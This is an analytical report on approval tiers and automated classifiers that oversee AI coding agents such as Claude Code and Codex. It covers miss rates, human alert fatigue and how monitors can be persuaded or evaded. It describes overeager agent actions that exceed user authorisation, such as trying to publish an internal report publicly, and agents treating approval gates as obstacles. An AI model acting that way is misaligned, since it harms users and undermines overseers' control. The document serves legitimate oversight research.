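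They also propose having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't sway them. Early evidence they cite suggests that people tend to dislike systems that reduce over-reliance on AI, so a company that judges its review process by user satisfaction might drop the most useful parts first.

Neither paper tests its proposals on people reviewing agents. Mitchell and colleagues draw many of theirs from research on other kinds of automation, including Ancker and colleagues' study of clinicians' reminders. They label two of their monitoring methods as new, one of which would track whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting reviewers' load but give no number for what a reviewer can sustain. A company would have to find its own limit by measuring how many mistakes reviewers miss at different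 loads.

### Planting cases with known answers

Both papers recommend planting known errors among the real requests and counting how many the reviewer catches. Reid and colleagues suggest using invented failures, past bad outputs and replays of near misses. They also propose having people judge past cases with no certain right answer, giving them plenty of time, and comparing their judgements with what reviewers decide at their normal workload. The difference measures how many dangers reviewers miss because of that workload.

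For example, a company could plant a payment to a supplier whose bank details don't match its records. The request must look real, and the system must never carry out the payment, even if the manager approves it. Afterwards she should learn whether she caught it, because real dangers may be too rare for her to learn from. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, rotation or retraining for a manager who misses several planted payments.

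A small number of planted cases gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 8 of 10, her true rate could plausibly be between 44% and 97%. If she catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71–87%. But a hundred planted cases use up review time, and if they greatly outnumber real dangers, reviewers may become more alert than usual, so the results would overstate how well the review process works. Pooling cases across a team is probably better than testing one person heavily. It also reduces the temptation to rank staff by their results, which matters because Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to perform well only on the measure.

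### What to measure in each tier

An approval rate can't show whether review works. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous, and each refuses 20, for an approval rate of 98%. One refuses exactly the dangerous requests, while the other refuses at random and on average catches fewer than one of them.

A change in the approval rate is just as ambiguous. If approvals rise from 90% to 98%, the agent may have improved, the company may have started sending safer requests, or the reviewer may have stopped reading. Review time helps tell these apart. Mitchell and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or when reviews don't get longer as the agent's work becomes more complex. Even then, the reviewer may have become faster with experience, and only cases with known answers can show whether they are still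 reading carefully.

The following measurements are more useful together than any of them alone:

| Measurement | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per person per hour | Whether anyone has time to read them | An average hides floods |
| Predictive value | Whether the tier deserves a response | It says nothing about dangers that triggered no alert |
| Response rate | Whether people act on the tier | Ignoring a needless alert is often correct |
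| Time spent reading | Whether people could have understood the request | An open window may go unread |
| Share of planted cases caught | Whether people notice known dangers | Planted cases may be easier than real ones |

The company needs these figures separately for each tier. If advisories make up 80% of its alerts and people sensibly ignore them, a poor response to warnings will barely affect the total. Responses to warnings are also the hardest to measure, because a manager who gets 12 warnings a year produces too few responses for a reliable rate. A monthly practice warning would double the number she has to answer, but it would show whether she still stops what she is doing when one arrives.

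The approval rate can do more harm if developers also use it to train the agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which a tired reviewer approves fluent, confident summaries without checking them, the developer counts each approval as a success, and training makes the next version's summaries even easier to approve. They propose checking approvals against independent measures of review quality before using the approvals in training. Planted cases could provide such a measure. If a reviewer missed most of the planted cases in a session, the approvals from that session are poor evidence that the agent did well.

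## Do approval tiers work for AI agents?

Approval tiers greatly reduce how often an AI agent interrupts people, and an automatic check can catch far more dangerous commands than people who click through prompts. In a test by Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, people caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and the automatic check caught 89%. How the check compares with a person who reads carefully is much less clear, and the people in the test had nothing of their own at stake.

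### Acting freely, reporting afterwards and asking first

Most agents take harmless actions freely, such as reading a file. They take some other actions on their own, such as making an edit the user can reverse, but leave a record for the user to check. For the rest, they wait for approval. Some agents also refuse a few actions outright.

Approval tiers for AI agents depend mainly on how much harm an action could do, how hard it would be to undo, and whether the user asked for it, whereas aviation tiers depend on how soon the crew must act. The approval criteria suit agents fairly well, because an agent that waits for an answer usually loses only time.

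OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a sandbox to limit which files and network connections the agent can reach. A separate approval policy determines when the agent must ask for permission. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes the same two layers for agents in the code editor Visual Studio Code. There, the sandbox still restricts a command after the user has approved it, which limits the damage from a careless approval.

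The approval gates themselves differ, according to documentation from OpenAI and Microsoft, Google's *Manage agent permissions* and, for Amazon, a summary by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026):

| Product | When the agent asks | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Codex | When it needs to go beyond its sandbox (a common setting) | Approve, refuse, or pass such requests to a reviewer agent |
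| Google, Android Studio agent | When it needs access that the user hasn't already granted | Allow the action once or always |
| Microsoft, Visual Studio Code | When the user's settings require confirmation | Answer each prompt, or bypass approvals for the session |
| Amazon, Bedrock Agents | Before it carries out a proposed action | Confirm the action, or take control and change its details |

Amazon's option to change the details is useful when an action is nearly right. A manager could cut the purchasing agent's order from 500 boxes to 50 instead of refusing it and explaining why. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, added a level between asking and refusing. Bengio and colleagues describe a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise actively while the agent was on a sensitive site such as email.

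Users can also turn off most approval prompts. GitHub (2026) announced a preview of an Autopilot setting for Visual Studio Code, in which the agent approves its own actions and works until the task is complete. People might want this because the default approvals interrupt the work. In a trial by Visual Studio Magazine (2026), the agent stopped nine times in one early test and 13 times in another under those defaults. Microsoft warns that Autopilot skips the prompts even for potentially destructive actions.

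Several companies now offer a setting in which a second AI model, instead of the user, answers most approval prompts. The French company Mistral is gradually introducing a "smart approve" setting that still asks the user about risky actions. OpenAI and Anthropic have published error rates for their own versions.

### How Claude Code sorts its actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company replaced most prompts with an automatic check. Auto mode has three tiers, which sort actions instead of alerts:

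- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
- Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions.
- A classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action, judges everything else. This includes most commands to the operating system, requests to websites and changes outside the project.

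Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program to run. Such a program can do almost anything, so the rule would let the most dangerous actions skip the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same information and reasons step by step before deciding, to filter out false alarms.

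Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions but removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. In one of Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching dangerous actions when all this material was included. By contrast, the reviewer agent in OpenAI's Codex receives the main agent's visible updates and the results of its actions, but not its hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

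Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and "overeager" actions, in which the agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would have approved. In one example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Similarly, the purchasing agent would be overeager if a manager asked it for printer paper and it signed a three-year supply contract.

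### What the second stage gains and loses

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send out private data missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

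Suppose 10,000 actions reach the classifier and 10 are dangerous. The first stage alone would wrongly block about 850 safe actions and miss 0.7 dangerous ones on average. Both stages together would wrongly block about 40 and miss 1.7. The second stage therefore prevents about 780 false blocks for each additional miss, so it is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false block.

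A false block in auto mode is much less disruptive than a needless question to a person, because the agent usually finds another way to continue. The second stage is still useful because auto mode returns control to the user after 20 blocks in a session. If false blocks came at random, the stricter first stage alone would reach that limit after about 235 checked actions, compared with about 5,000 for both stages. Without the second stage, a long session would therefore bring back many of the interruptions that auto mode otherwise avoids.

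Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number" for the risk that remains. But the figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those were also harder for the classifier to recognise, the real miss rate would be higher.

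In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared record of earlier changes, and approval of one action doesn't authorise a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

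Tiers usually address a different weakness. A higher severity rating wouldn't help here, since the classifier had already identified these actions as severe. It lacked information about what the user had authorised, and only the user can clarify that when the messages are ambiguous.

### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the reason back to the agent, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. The user doesn't have to do anything. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

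Repeated blocks suggest either that the agent is trying to do something the user wouldn't want or that the classifier lacks information about the project. A person can often tell which, but the user, like the driver of an automated car, may have been doing something else for an hour and must first work out what the agent was attempting. A delay is much safer here than on a motorway, so the user has time to do this, but the prompt can't ensure that they do.

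OpenAI's Codex has similar limits. It stops its current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The rolling count suits very long sessions better than a cumulative one, because isolated false blocks don't add up over hours. Ten refusals in 50 reviews is a rate of 20%, far above the roughly 1% that OpenAI reports in normal use.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate that normal use with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

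| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer agent | 720 |
| – approved | 713 |
| – refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| – refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The sandbox therefore prevents most of the questions, and the reviewer agent reduces the remaining interruptions by a factor of 240. In artificial tests, the reviewer agent refused 90.3% of overeager actions. The two companies used different cases, so their error rates aren't comparable, but both checks miss a substantial minority of the actions they are meant to stop.

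Users can override either check, within limits. In Codex, an approval covers one retry of the exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block. Claude Code's classifier likewise requires the user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Its default rules put a hard stop on the agent sending secrets or private code to outside destinations, but users can still do so by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves.

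### One dangerous command among many prompts

The evidence that auto mode is safer than manual approval comes mainly from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with the agent in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

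The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published comparisons give the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

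Adding a tester's review to the classifier would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%, and people would have had to keep answering all the prompts that auto mode removes. This is a strong argument against adding routine human approval after the classifier, at least of the kind these testers gave.

The earlier rule for weighing misses against needless questions supports the same conclusion. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless question, asking a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangers is worthwhile only when the probability of danger is above about 13%, and few routine commands are that risky.

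A reviewer also has to let safe commands through, since one who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused or how many the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. The 0.4% false-block rate makes indiscriminate blocking an unlikely explanation for the 89%, but it comes from the separate test on employees' work.

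### How much was fatigue?

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like alert fatigue and gives some support to Turan's model of a reviewer who tires.

But fatigue explains only part of the problem. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands and rejected only about 17%. In Turan's model, a reviewer starts out perfect and never falls below 20% reliability, so these testers began below the model's worst case. Breaks and rotation might have kept their rejection rate near 17%, still far too low for a safeguard. They also needed a reason to read the prompt and enough knowledge to recognise the danger.

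Fatigue might not be the only cause of the decline. People who approve every prompt without reading get through more prompts than people who stop to think. If the dangerous command came at different points for different people, the group that saw it after 50 prompts may have included more of these people who don't read. To isolate the effect of fatigue, researchers would have to randomly assign when the command appears and count everyone who started, including people who never reached it.

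The testers might also have behaved differently at work. Deleting a database in an environment made for the study harms nobody, so approving quickly was a sensible way to finish a paid task. Developers whose own files were at risk would probably be more careful and more likely to notice that a command didn't belong. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The first effect seems likely to be larger, in which case 13.6% understates the share people catch in their own projects, but that share would have to be more than six times as high to reach 89%.

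### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in customers' sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged them. An AI model graded the severity of each harmful action from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had requested it.

In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode, the agent took a harmful action at severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Level 7 includes deleting rows from a working company database. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

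These sessions involved real projects, which addresses the main weakness of the experiment. But users chose their own mode, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the mode from the effect of the work. For example, people might have approved by hand because they were working on riskier systems.

The published percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode is less harmful overall. If monitoring flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm at the reported rates, making auto mode slightly worse. If monitoring flagged both kinds equally often, auto mode would be much better.

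Anthropic also cites a customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block. It treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

Outside organisations also tested the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a two-week trial with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This suggests that the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied.

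A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in a file or web page to redirect the agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models it tested in auto mode. This is mostly evidence about the models, because even with permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, leaving auto mode almost nothing to prevent. The attempts were also ten repetitions of 72 scenarios, so they were less varied than 720 different attacks would be.

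Anthropic commissioned that test and has a commercial interest in longer autonomous sessions, though it also published the unflattering 17% miss rate. The gap in the tester study is large enough to make it believable that the classifier beats habitual clicking. A reliable estimate of the gap would require an independent, randomised study in people's own projects.

### Why people reject plans but approve commands

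Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may well be true, but the two rates measure different decisions, since a prompt covers a single action and a plan covers the work as a whole.

At a permission prompt, the user decides whether one command may run. Most commands are routine, so an attentive reviewer could reasonably approve 97% of them. When reviewing a plan, the user decides whether the work should be done that way, and may say no for many harmless reasons, such as preferring another design or having made a vague first request. In Claude Code, the negative answer is "No, keep planning", which invites the user to suggest a change and is closer to editing a draft than to blocking a dangerous action.

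Suppose the purchasing agent proposes to buy 40 chairs from three suppliers. The manager rejects the plan because she wants them all in the same colour. Her refusal shows that she read the plan, but she might still have missed a false bank account number.

There are still good reasons to expect users to review plans better than single commands. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and describes a purpose the user can compare with the original request. A single command may be a long line of code whose effect depends on the previous twenty commands. In the terms used for cockpit alerts, a user reviewing a plan has more time and a clearer picture of the consequences.

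But plans have a serious gap because they describe what the agent intends at the start, and overeager actions often come later, when something fails and the agent improvises. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public site. A user could have read the original plan carefully and still had no chance to object. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, so approving a plan may make people less watchful afterwards.

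To test plan review, researchers would need to plant known dangers in both plans and commands and compare the share that reviewers catch. Catching 40% in plans and 14% in commands, for example, would be evidence that people review plans better than commands, but the 39% rejection rate is not.

Anthropic reported in its earlier account of auto mode that users approved 93% of prompts, so the share they refuse has apparently fallen by more than half. That doesn't by itself show that people have become less careful, since the most careful users may have stopped using manual approval.

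Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts had become a nuisance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI also found that a sizable minority of its internal users had allowed every command that began with "python". Even an imperfect classifier is a clear improvement over alerts that people had in effect switched off.

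### What experienced users do

An earlier Anthropic study, which The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises, found that people rely less on approvals as they gain experience:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which they approve everything automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Work steps that they interrupt | About 5% | About 9% |

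Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The second approach is management by exception, which Dekker and Woods studied in air traffic control. In both settings, evidence of trouble may arrive too late.

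Some of the increase in interruptions would be expected even if nothing else had changed, because users who approve everything automatically no longer get prompts to refuse, and interrupting is one of the few ways left to object. The figures show that experienced users remain active, but don't measure whether these users prevent more harm. People who have completed hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who tried the agent a few times and stopped.

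Many interruptions have little to do with safety. Anthropic found that 32% were to correct the agent or give it missing information, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help. Interruption also works poorly against the worst actions. A user can stop a bad redesign halfway through, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before they have read it.

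The agent's own questions are another check. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Most of these questions were about preferences or missing information, and only 11% were requests for approval before an action. They could still prevent overeager behaviour. For example, an agent that asks which job to cancel can avoid cancelling a colleague's. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. This saves time but weakens the protection.

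### What should still go to a person

Outside experts largely accept that people can't usefully approve every action. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is the better arrangement. But he notes that 11% of dangerous commands still got through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm, which protects users even when both they and the classifier are wrong.

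Mitchell and colleagues are more critical of the overall direction. They argue that people who supervise automation lose the skills and awareness that supervision requires. A user who answers three prompts a week may have more patience for each one but know too little about the work to judge it. One of their proposals is batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and the user examines all the changes together. Auto mode makes this possible for edits inside a project, but batch review doesn't suit payments or emails, because the user can't take them back at review.

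They also recommend that the person who oversees an agent shouldn't be the one who benefits from a quick approval, but a developer answering approval prompts is usually both. OpenAI gives a similar reason for using a separate reviewer agent: the main agent's training rewards it for completing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval gate as an obstacle. Separating the roles removes one motive for carelessness, though a reviewer built from a similar model may share some of the main agent's blind spots.

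The 2026 Singapore Consensus, to which more than 100 researchers, officials and company employees contributed, supports a graded approach. In its companion report on agents, Bengio and colleagues recommend human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They cite a Singapore government framework that names four triggers for human approval. Applied to the purchasing agent, these might be:

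| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| High stakes | A contract worth a month's budget |
| Irreversible action | A non-refundable deposit |
| Unusual behaviour | Ten orders in an hour from an agent that normally places two |
| A boundary set by the user | A supplier that the manager has ruled out |

The report describes the approach that companies and governments are converging on, based partly on the companies' own accounts. It is good evidence that they agree, but it doesn't test whether the approach prevents harm. Its contributors list research on how people actually use and oversee agents as a key priority.

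They also recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. This is reasonable for common mistakes but difficult for rare ones. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 10,000 is harmful, a company would need about 30,000 comparable actions without a single harmful one, and would have to be sure it hadn't missed any harm. A new model or kind of task would make much of that record irrelevant.

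Anthropic recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a company's customers depend on. This advice is compatible with a study in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, because the study tested a single prompt among many routine ones, which is a different task from spending half an hour examining one important change. Anthropic also concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who already review every action carefully. Its advice rests on judgement, since no study has yet measured how much better such careful review is.

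Users can build this into auto mode by adding "ask" rules, which require a prompt for particular commands. A few well-chosen rules would create a small top tier that still interrupts people. Telling the agent "don't deploy until I've checked" is less dependable. The classifier treats the instruction as a reason to block, but the instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed "deny" rule for anything the agent must not do.

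### Changes since October 2026

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and Visual Studio Code on every plan and with every cloud provider. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law still start with manual approval.

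Programs that run Claude Code with nobody present now also start in manual mode, where any action that needs approval fails unless the developer has provided for it in advance. If the developer chooses auto mode instead, reaching the limit of three or 20 blocks no longer ends the run. Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

Anthropic has also added a permission prompt to Claude Code that appears the first time the agent uses its file tools to read something outside its working folders. The user can make the answer apply to all later sessions. The prompt appears once, when the answer is likely to matter, instead of repeatedly.

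The published rates of 0.4% and 17% come from an older version of the classifier, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Claude Sonnet 5, with a much longer list of actions to block. The newer version may well miss fewer actions that should be blocked, but a longer list can also produce more false blocks, and the old rates don't show which effect is larger.
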